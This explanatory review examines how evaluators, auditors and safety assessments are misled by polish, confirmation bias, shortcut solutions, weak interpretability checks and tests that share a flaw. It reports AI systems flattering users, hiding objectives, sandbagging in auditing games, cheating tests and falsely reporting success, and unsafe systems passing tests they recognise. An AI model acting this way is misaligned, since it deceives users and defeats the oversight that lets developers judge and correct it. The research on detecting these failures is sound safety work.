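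OpenAI released the update, which had good metrics, despite a few people's unfavorable impressions. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company now calls the launch "the wrong call" and has promised to block future releases over such problems even when the metrics look good.

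The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who enjoys a flattering reply may later regret taking its advice, but a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. OpenAI had treated approval as a sign that an answer was good for the user. It had plenty of data, but none that could have contradicted this assumption, because it hadn't tracked whether users actually benefited.

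This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. Several changes went out together, so we can't tell from the episode how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The feedback also came from users rather than from paid evaluators with instructions, a difference that Chandna and colleagues consider important. They accept that training on user feedback has already misled people.

### Do the labels express preferences at all?

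Some labels may come from the evaluators Ghafouri and colleagues described, who have no stable preference, rather than from evaluators who have preferences but give polish too much weight. Their argument draws on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related.

If evaluators without a preference choose at random, their labels weaken the signal but don't reverse it. A reversal requires labels that systematically favor the wrong answer. Suppose polish has no weight and the correct bridge answer wins 73 percent of comparisons. If half the evaluators choose at random instead, it still wins about 62 percent.

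Some unstable labels are biased in one direction, because evaluators who form a preference on the spot can base it on polish. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from the harm ratings mentioned earlier, the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors that favored neither side would be unlikely to shift the average this much. The researchers also acknowledge that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences.

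Wu tested how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it claimed that Lucifer is a planet.

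This result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because an evaluator can have a good reason for a choice and forget a moment later which answer it was. The page displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember a text they had read once to notice the swap. Some people who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

Random labels can also do more harm than the coin-toss arithmetic suggests, because the usual checks barely detect them. In Wu's experiments, swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping about 16 percent halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers, and swapping about 33 percent did the same in a larger model. With half the labels swapped, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking at random,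 but the reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

### When style is part of quality

Evaluators can reasonably prefer a polished answer when it is clearer than an equally sound alternative. A numbered list is easier to follow while cooking, and an explanation that nobody can understand is a poor one even if every sentence is true. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked more than 100 disabled people to compare GPT-4o's notes on ableist language with notes by other disabled people. Participants agreed equally with both but preferred the AI model's notes for their consistency and accessible style. They also valued the emotional depth of the human notes.

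In the Bradley-Terry example, the right value of b may therefore be above zero. If polish deserves a weight of 0.3, the correct bridge answer is still better by 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, and evaluators who use b = 1 still choose wrongly. They would be right to prefer the other answer only if polish deserved a weight above two-thirds, which is hard to defend when the steel total is wrong but might be easier to defend for a bedtime story.

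The weight may also depend on whether evaluators see answers side by side. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government website where people ask a question, compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Its developers observe that differences in style are more noticeable when two answers appear together. Most chatbot users see only one answer, so labels from these comparisons may overstate how much style matters to those users.

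The same label can therefore come from an evaluator who takes style as a sign of correctness, one who has no stable preference, or one who values style for itself. Each explanation predicts different results in tests that a developer could run:

| Test | Style taken as a sign of correctness | No stable preference | Style valued for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again weeks later | Same choice | Choice often changes | Same choice |
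| Ask only which answer is correct | Still favors the polished answer | No consistent lean | Polish makes no difference |
| Point out the error in the polished answer | Switches to the correct answer | Unpredictable | May keep the polished answer |
| Compare two answers known to be equally correct | Little or no lean | No consistent lean | Favors the polished answer |

People can fit more than one column. Someone who forms a preference from whatever stands out may favor polish in one page layout and something else in another. Changing the order or layout of the answers would help identify such cases.

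For a confident tone, the existing evidence favors the first explanation. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether a text contained factual errors, not whether they liked it, and tone still affected the answers in a consistent direction. Neither a taste for confident prose nor random choice can explain that. Many evaluators may simply find lists easier to read, however, since people chose them even when the researchers had tried to keep the content the same. The even split on flattery is harder to interpret, because most people may have had no preference, or some may have liked being flattered while others disliked it. Showing the same people the same pairs again would help distinguish these possibilities.

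## What happens when evaluators check an answer they expect to be right?

Many of the evaluators who accepted confident or convincing wrong answers had only a few minutes and little ability to look anything up. More time and internet access should help them catch errors. But evaluators usually see the answer before they check it, as annotators do when they correct labels an AI system has suggested, and they often believe the system is right most of the time.

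Psychologists describe two biases that can affect evaluators who expect an answer to be right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias leads people to follow wrong advice and, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes, to miss problems that the system didn't flag. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, whether or not the belief came from a machine.

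### Twenty minutes of research

For *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then did so again after reading GPT-4's answer and explanation, and a third time after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI chatbots. This setup is open consultancy, since GPT-4 chose which answer to argue for.

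The researchers told participants that the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. About half the participants also received six research questions per item, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

The guidance didn't help. Participants who received it got 73 percent of the questions right, and those who didn't got 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75 percent without doing any research.

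The research helped somewhat, because participants moved further toward GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. But on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants' average confidence in its answer rose after the research.

A Bayesian who correctly judged the strength of each piece of evidence would, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. If an answer is wrong, the expected change in the log odds that it is right is

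Σ P(D | wrong) ln[P(D | right) / P(D | wrong)] = −K,

where D is whatever the research turns up and K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what people find when an answer is wrong and when it is right. K is never negative, so research can mislead a good reasoner on a particular question but shouldn't do so on average. Twelve questions are few enough for bad luck to explain part of the rise. Still, the result suggests that participants overestimated how much their findings supported GPT-4.

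Paying for accuracy didn't prevent this. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that the first 67 participants earned a fixed fee per question, while the later 39 also received $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly. Both groups became more confident in wrong answers after their research. Among the first 67, those with the guidance did slightly worse (72 percent) than those without it (74 percent). The later group showed no such difference, but they had also received different instructions.

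Another ten people answered the questions using web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers, and got 73 percent right. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50 and 58 percent. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have held back the people who were best at research, but this group was very small and was recruited separately from the randomized trial.

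### Why finding no contradiction is weak evidence

Participants' notes suggest what went wrong. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer reported finding nothing that specifically disputed it, and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." This would be a good inference if people could usually find and recognize evidence against a wrong answer, but a layperson researching surgery for 20 minutes often can't.

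Let c be the chance that a person finds a contradiction when the answer is wrong, and suppose they never find one when it is right. After an unsuccessful search,

new odds that the answer is right = old odds × 1/(1 − c).

Participants who believed GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time would start at odds of 3 to 1.

| Chance of finding the contradiction if the answer is wrong | Belief in the answer after finding nothing |
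|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% |

A participant whose confidence rises from 75 to 95 percent after finding nothing is reasoning as if they would have found the contradiction 84 percent of the time. An expert might find it that often, but a beginner probably wouldn't.

More searching helps only if the new searches could succeed where the earlier ones failed. Ten independent searches, each with a 10 percent chance of finding the contradiction, would find it 65 percent of the time, so finding nothing would justify a belief of 90 percent. But if the participant keeps missing the contradiction because they don't know that a legal term has a special meaning, nine further searches may add nothing, and the belief should stay at 77 percent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a mathematical treatment of people checking an AI system's claims, allows for a similar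 problem by making its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

GPT-4's guidance often failed to raise the chance of finding a contradiction. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to review the six research questions for each of the 12 wrong answers. On average, the specialists thought 39 percent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55 percent.

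One of the Lojban items shows how evaluators can find support for an answer without testing it. Participants had to decide which of two sentences means "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ only in one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second. GPT-4 sensibly suggested checking the meanings of those two words first, but it also suggested checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I" and the construction for "can only", which appear in both sentences. Confirming these shows that parts of GPT-4's explanation are accurate, but it doesn't help determine which sentence is correct. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any claim in the explanation made participants more confident in the final answer.

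### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment had suggested that people could get good answers from an unreliable system just by talking to it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people four-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many specialized subjects. People and the model each scored 57.2 percent on their own, and the best prompting method raised the model's score to 65.6 percent. People who could chat with the model scored 75.4 percent. Participants said it helped to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to cross-examine the model in fresh conversations.

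Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed 399 of these attempts. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and accuracy was highest when they didn't consult the model. The same pattern appeared in data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simpler strategy may explain part of the gain, in which participants answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the others.

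The message counts don't prove this, because a hard question could cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy would have been enough. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, a score of 57.2 percent means that they know about 43 percent of the answers. If they accept the model's answer on the other 57 percent, and the model is right on 57.2 percent of those, the combined score is

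0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756,

or almost exactly the 75.4 percent that Bowman and colleagues measured. The close match is partly luck, since people often have hunches, and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. Even so, a score of 75 percent doesn't require anyone to notice a mistake in the model's reasoning.

The same calculation shows why the gain can disappear as models improve. Let k be the share of questions people know, and m the model's accuracy on those questions. The strategy beats the model alone by k(1 − m), because people correct the model only when they know the answer and the model gets it wrong. Suppose a better model gets every question that people know right, plus 80 percent of the rest. It scores about 89 percent with or without a person checking it, because the person accepts all 11 wrong answers in every hundred. A developer who saw only the rise from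 75 to 89 percent might think that oversight had improved, even though people had stopped correcting any errors.

Bowman and colleagues also tested people on long stories, with too little time to read them in full. People and the model together scored 76.8 percent, about 10 points above the model's best score alone. The reanalysis found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on this task. Participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story. This is a real check because a person can confirm a quotation without reading the whole text.

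Bowman and colleagues were cautious about their results. They revealed the correct answer after each question, which supervisors couldn't do if the system knew more than they did. On each of the two tasks, they also excluded the best of the five participants, because that person had outperformed the model without help.

Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few laypeople could answer. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on subjects similar to those in the main study. Participants could question GPT-3.5 but not search the internet, and they received advice based on the strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

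Participants were right 55 percent of the time before consulting the model. Afterward, those who had not read the two arguments scored 69 percent, significantly below the 75 percent the model scored alone. Those who had read them scored 73 percent, not significantly different from either the model or the other group. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. The arguments amounted to a single round of debate, and the team didn't test more rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examines multi-round debates with human judges.

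Some participants did catch the model's mistakes. In 72 conversations, they answered correctly even though GPT-3.5 had been wrong when the researchers asked it the question directly. In 20 of these, the model happened to support the correct answer this time. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, combined several of its replies to work out the answer, or did both. Catching contradictions depends on the model being inconsistent, so a model that held the same false belief throughout a conversation, or was good at deception, would give participants far fewer contradictions to find.

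### When experts trust an AI system too little

Evaluators can also give an AI system's judgment too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the chance that patients had various abnormalities visible on chest X-rays. For some patients, the radiologists also saw an AI system's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five chest specialists.

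By this standard, the AI system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, the gap between their estimates and the system's shrank by 18 percent, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Seeing the estimates made them more accurate when the system was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the system didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

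To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

ln(final odds) = b × ln(L) + d × ln(own odds).

The radiologist's own odds are those they would give without help, and L is the likelihood ratio of the AI system's estimate. A Bayesian would set b and d to 1 and count in L only what the estimate adds to the radiologist's own reading. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI system's evidence much less weight than their own. They also treated the two sources of evidence as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

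Ignoring this overlap can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 percent of patients have some abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 40 percent, while the AI system puts it at 30 percent. Suppose also that 30 percent of patients who receive this pair of estimates have the abnormality. The radiologist should then lower their estimate to 30 percent. But a radiologist who treats the system's 30 percent as independent evidence will compare it with the 10 percent rate among all patients and count it in favor of the abnormality. L is then (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), or about 3.9, and with the fitted weights the radiologist's estimate rises from 40 to about 50 percent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap reverses the direction of the evidence in 22.5 percent of assessments.

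Giving the AI system too little weight can't explain this harm on its own. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who makes only that mistake, and gives their own evidence its full weight, still benefits from seeing the estimate, because they move in the right direction but not far enough. Because radiologists also ignored the overlap, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI system alone, unless training can correct both errors.

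Like the freelancers who checked the shared Lojban phrases, the radiologists misjudged how much a piece of evidence added to what they already knew. The error is about how the new evidence depends on what they already knew, so telling evaluators to trust AI systems less, or more, wouldn't fix it. Individual radiologists differed widely, though, and 48 percent improved with the AI system's help.

Radiologists can also trust an AI system too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms and saw a deliberately wrong AI rating on 12 of them. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. That system suggested a single category, while the chest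 X-ray system gave probabilities, which may be easier to discount. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the different results.

### Newer systems and expert judges

GPT-4 is now well out of date. Recchia and colleagues also acknowledge that the bias might be weaker with expert judges or on answers that are easier to check. Their two-choice questions simplify the task, because someone who rejects one answer knows the other is right. An evaluator who finds a flaw in a report or a computer program still has to decide how much it matters.

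Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested experts more directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer with cited sources from a system built on Llama 4 Scout. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But the counts in the paper imply that the AI system was right 87.5 percent of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

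Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported the system's answer. When the physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one source supported the system. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. The physicians' response still resembles that of the freelancers, who became more confident in wrong answers when they found partial support. Across all cases, an answer with a supporting source was more likely to be right, so physicians had good reason to take citations seriously.

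*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues with a similar overall result. Physicians made better diagnoses with AI help than with conventional resources, but the trial didn't show that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone. An experiment that compares assisted people only with unassisted people can therefore seem successful even if the assisted people's checking adds nothing to the AI's accuracy.

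Trust can also grow with use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right or begun to check it less carefully, and the rejection rate alone can't show which.

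Replacing human evaluators with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested whether AI judges would keep a correct verdict on another AI agent's work after reading a prior opinion that contradicted it. Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned 29 of 61 correct verdicts on one set of tasks and 43 of 107 on another.

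## How do wrong assumptions mislead audits and safety assessments?

Because auditors can seldom observe a hidden fault directly, they rely on stand-in tests, or proxies, such as a test of honesty.

By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies the odds that a system is safe by the ratio P(result | safe) / P(result | unsafe). The auditor sees the result but usually has to assume the two probabilities. Suppose an auditor starts at even odds and believes that safe systems always pass the honesty test, while unsafe ones pass it a quarter of the time. A pass then raises the odds of safety to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. But if unsafe systems recognize the test and behave well during it, they pass every time too. A pass is then no evidence of safety, and the auditor should have stayed at 50 percent.

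### Right answers and the ability behind them

Auditors usually test whether a system can reason about science by counting its correct final answers. They assume that it reached them through the reasoning the questions were meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a correct solution a hack if a shortcut replaces the tested ability at an essential step and if the reasoning doesn't independently establish the answer. A solution isn't a hack merely because its method differs from the official one.

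One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one matched. None of these steps is false, so a grader who looks only for false steps will miss the shortcut. To recognize it, the grader has to know which ability the problem was meant to test and ask whether the whole strategy uses that ability. Trying candidates can be legitimate in another problem if experts accept the method there and the search covers every possibility.

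This shortcut doesn't matter to someone who only needs the factors, but it would mislead an auditor who took the answer as evidence of skill in number theory. A number has only one prime factorization, so a matching product proves that the six primes are correct, however they were found.

Experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, and judged 35.2 percent to be hacks. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an AI judge had flagged, so this rate doesn't show how often hacks normally occur. To count hacks in a larger set, they used a panel of three AI models guided by the experts' labels. The panel flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems, 28.3 percent at competition level, and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. These figures include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Among correct answers to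 the harder problems, the flagged share ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 percent for GPT-4.1, an older model. Excluding flagged answers lowered GPT-5.5's score from 48.1 to 38.0 percent.

Ren and colleagues describe their reported hack rates as minimums, because the panel missed 39 percent of the hacks that experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17 percent of the clean solutions. But at those error rates, the panel undercounts only when more than about 30 percent of solutions are hacks. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were hacks, it would catch 61 and wrongly flag about 150 others, making the reported rate 21 percent instead of 10. The panel flagged almost nothing on easy problems, so its false-alarm rate must be far lower there, and some of the rise in reported hacking with difficulty could come from extra false alarms.

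In another experiment, which relied less on the panel, the researchers instructed three leading models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline problems they couldn't solve rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5 percent of problems, and their accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell much less, from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. Much of the lost accuracy had therefore probably come from shortcuts, although the instructions also made the models give up on some physics problems they could have solved.

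### Explanations that look sensible

Auditors can also try to find out how a system reached its answer. For image classifiers, they often use saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of a picture mattered most. If a classifier labels a photo "bird" and the map highlights the bird, people may find the explanation convincing because they would have looked at the bird themselves.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a classifier has learned. They replaced the classifier's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained classifiers on pictures with shuffled labels, which removed any real connection between picture and label. A map that explains what a classifier has learned should change in both cases.

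Randomizing the classifier changed the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of it the researchers randomized. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. With a third group of methods, the numbers changed but the pictures still looked sensible. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several layers, even though the pattern of positive and negative values was now unrelated to the original.

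If a scrambled classifier is as likely as a trained one to produce a sensible-looking map, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and the map's appearance is no evidence of what the classifier learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that other factors can distort these comparisons, and reports that guided and plain backpropagation did equally well on tasks designed to remove those factors. This weakens the case against particular methods more than it weakens the warning about judging maps by eye.

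Researchers have since run similar checks on sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks used to examine a language model by breaking its internal activity into thousands of "features", each active on only a few inputs. Another AI model then describes each feature in words, and a standard score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that language models with random weights often scored about as well on these metrics as trained ones. The scores didn't capture a difference in the models' features. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words or word fragments, while those in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers.

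Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. One partly random version scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. They also built artificial data whose true features they knew. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data. High scores are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

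### Do these tools help auditors find hidden faults?

A tool with a poor score could still help an auditor find a fault, so researchers also test tools in auditing games, where one team plants a fault in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. Three of four human teams found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. This shows that people can find such a fault, but not how much the tools helped.

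*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. Human auditors had to work out which of five models were hiding abilities. They classified only one correctly, missing one of the two that were and accusing all three harmless models. When they could also retrain the models, they got two right. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

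The opposing team had given harmless models odd habits, and the auditors often took oddness as a sign of concealment. A tool for detecting deception from a model's internal activity was right about one model but raised false alarms about others, so the auditors found it hard to trust. One team and five models are too few to estimate a success rate, and the opponents were trying to fool the auditors, which a developer normally wouldn't do.

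Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents as auditors to get larger numbers. They trained 56 models to show one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, and not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model many times, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5 percent of attempts succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by generating varied openings for the model to continue, without examining the model's internals.

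Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped with some models and hurt with others. One tool meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent. The altered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time. In other cases, a tool found the right evidence, but the agent misread it. Summaries of test conversations described one model as growing steadily more enthusiastic, which was its hidden behavior, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Chinn and Brewer's students could similarly accept a result and still explain it with the wrong theory.

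These results come from tests with one fairly small AI model as the auditor, and planted faults may differ from natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary with how researchers train a behavior into a model. In this study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for surprising behaviors that nobody had planted, and asked AI agents to predict how edits to the prompt would change them. Agents with tools that read the model's internal activity predicted no better than agents that read only the transcript. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a summary of the study, adds that this held for all three tools and that the agents hadn't ignored them.

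An explanation may not be useful if it tells people little they couldn't already see. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two experiments in which people made decisions with AI help. Explanations helped people decide which texts were deceptive, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because there the explanations added little new information. A map that highlights the bird also adds little to what the picture already showed, but an auditor may treat it as new evidence, like the radiologists who counted the same X-ray twice.

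### Three tests with one flaw

The same double counting can occur when auditors combine several tests. Suppose a system passes a set of honesty questions, a simulated office task and an inspection of its internal activity. Each result alone favors safety by 4 to 1, and the auditor starts at even odds. If the tests are independent, the odds multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a 98.5 percent chance that the system is safe. But all three tests might work only if the system doesn't recognize that it is being tested. If they share that flaw completely, an unsafe system that passes one will pass them all. The second and third results add nothing, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance.

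Even a small overlap can matter. Suppose safe systems always pass, and an unsafe system has a 10 percent chance of being able to recognize all such tests and therefore pass them. Otherwise, it passes each one independently with probability one-sixth. It still passes any single test 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 25 percent of the time, so each result alone is as strong evidence as before.

| Tests passed | All independent | 10% chance of a shared flaw | All share one flaw |
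|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 90.6% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 90.9% | 80% |

In the middle column, the odds can never exceed 10 to 1, because an unsafe system has at least a 10 percent chance of passing every test. A fourth test that works even if the system recognizes it would help more than a hundred more like the first three. The auditor can't detect the overlap from the results, because three passes look the same in every column.

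How much this matters depends on the harm the system could do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a safety claim should need stronger evidence when the consequences of its being false would be more severe and irreversible. A remaining risk of 9 percent might be tolerable for a chatbot that occasionally flatters its users, but not for one that could help cause a disaster.

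### When AI systems do the safety research

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors of this kind could become more dangerous if AI agents take over much of the research on whether the next, more capable system is safe. Developers would combine that research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the new system isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

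Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what can be inferred from a proxy about the real property, or combining pieces of evidence that could be wrong for the same reason. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest the new system is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do, and that theory is false, all ten may be wrong. Even if every paper reports its results and uncertainty correctly, an assessment that treats the papers as independent will be too confident.

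Bowkis and colleagues also expect reviewers to miss more errors in AI-written research than in human work, partly because training AI agents on reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers overlook. Some may be mistakes that people would be unlikely to make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the system being tested. Agents may also share training data and internal settings, so their papers may repeat one another's mistakes. They can also produce papers faster than people can review them.

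Most of these steps are arguments rather than measurements:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| AI agents make serious errors on hard tasks | Measured. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of attempts |
| Training for approval leaves errors that reviewers miss | Argued for safety research. Wang measured a similar effect in school mathematics, with an AI judge |
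| Agents' errors are unlike human ones and harder to catch | Argued from hypothetical examples |
| AI-written papers share more errors than human ones | Argued. Shi and colleagues measured overlapping errors between AI models, but on other tasks |
| Ignoring shared errors makes an assessment overconfident | Follows from the arithmetic when the evidence is favorable |
| Developers can't rely on later experience to correct the assessment | Argued |

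The coding figures come from the companies that made the models. They show that agents make errors, but not that reviewers miss them, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors of this kind are relatively easy to catch. Their conclusion depends on errors becoming harder to catch as the work becomes harder to check.

### Can iteration and expert review correct the errors?

Science has often recovered from widely shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists generally believed that light traveled through a medium called the ether. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon that belief. AI safety research might similarly correct itself as later experiments expose earlier errors.

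Bowkis and colleagues accept that this usually works, but only when people discover a mistake before it does irreparable harm. Physicists could be wrong about the ether for decades without danger. But if an overconfident assessment leads a developer to release a dangerous system, the first clear evidence that the assessment was wrong could be a catastrophe.

Repeated trials can work well on failures that researchers know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods for ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods reduced them significantly on public benchmarks. Developers can also learn from the mistakes of today's weaker systems, which are less dangerous. But they still have to judge whether a benchmark measures the failure they care about and whether a lesson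 from a weaker system applies to a stronger one, because more trials on the same benchmark can't answer either question.

Expert review could help with those judgments if experts are good at them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced AI safety researchers agree about which research proposals are better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

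Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between two proposals agreed with those of researchers in the other pair 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Overall agreement was no higher afterward. Only preferences held with strong confidence after discussion showed clear agreement, at 68 percent, and these made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. The final benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate agreement on these at 77 percent. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

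Discussion can easily resolve some disagreements. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21 percent from weighing qualities such as importance and novelty differently. Different expectations often come from different structural assumptions, which discussion can reveal without showing who is right.

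Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers have no skill. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two equally good reviewers each pick it with probability p and make independent errors, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 53 percent would then fit reviewers who are right 62 percent of the time, and 68 percent would fit reviewers who are right 80 percent of the time. But reviewers who share a wrong assumption can also agree often, and TASTE can't distinguish them from accurate reviewers because it compares researchers' judgments with one another rather than with how the projects turned out.

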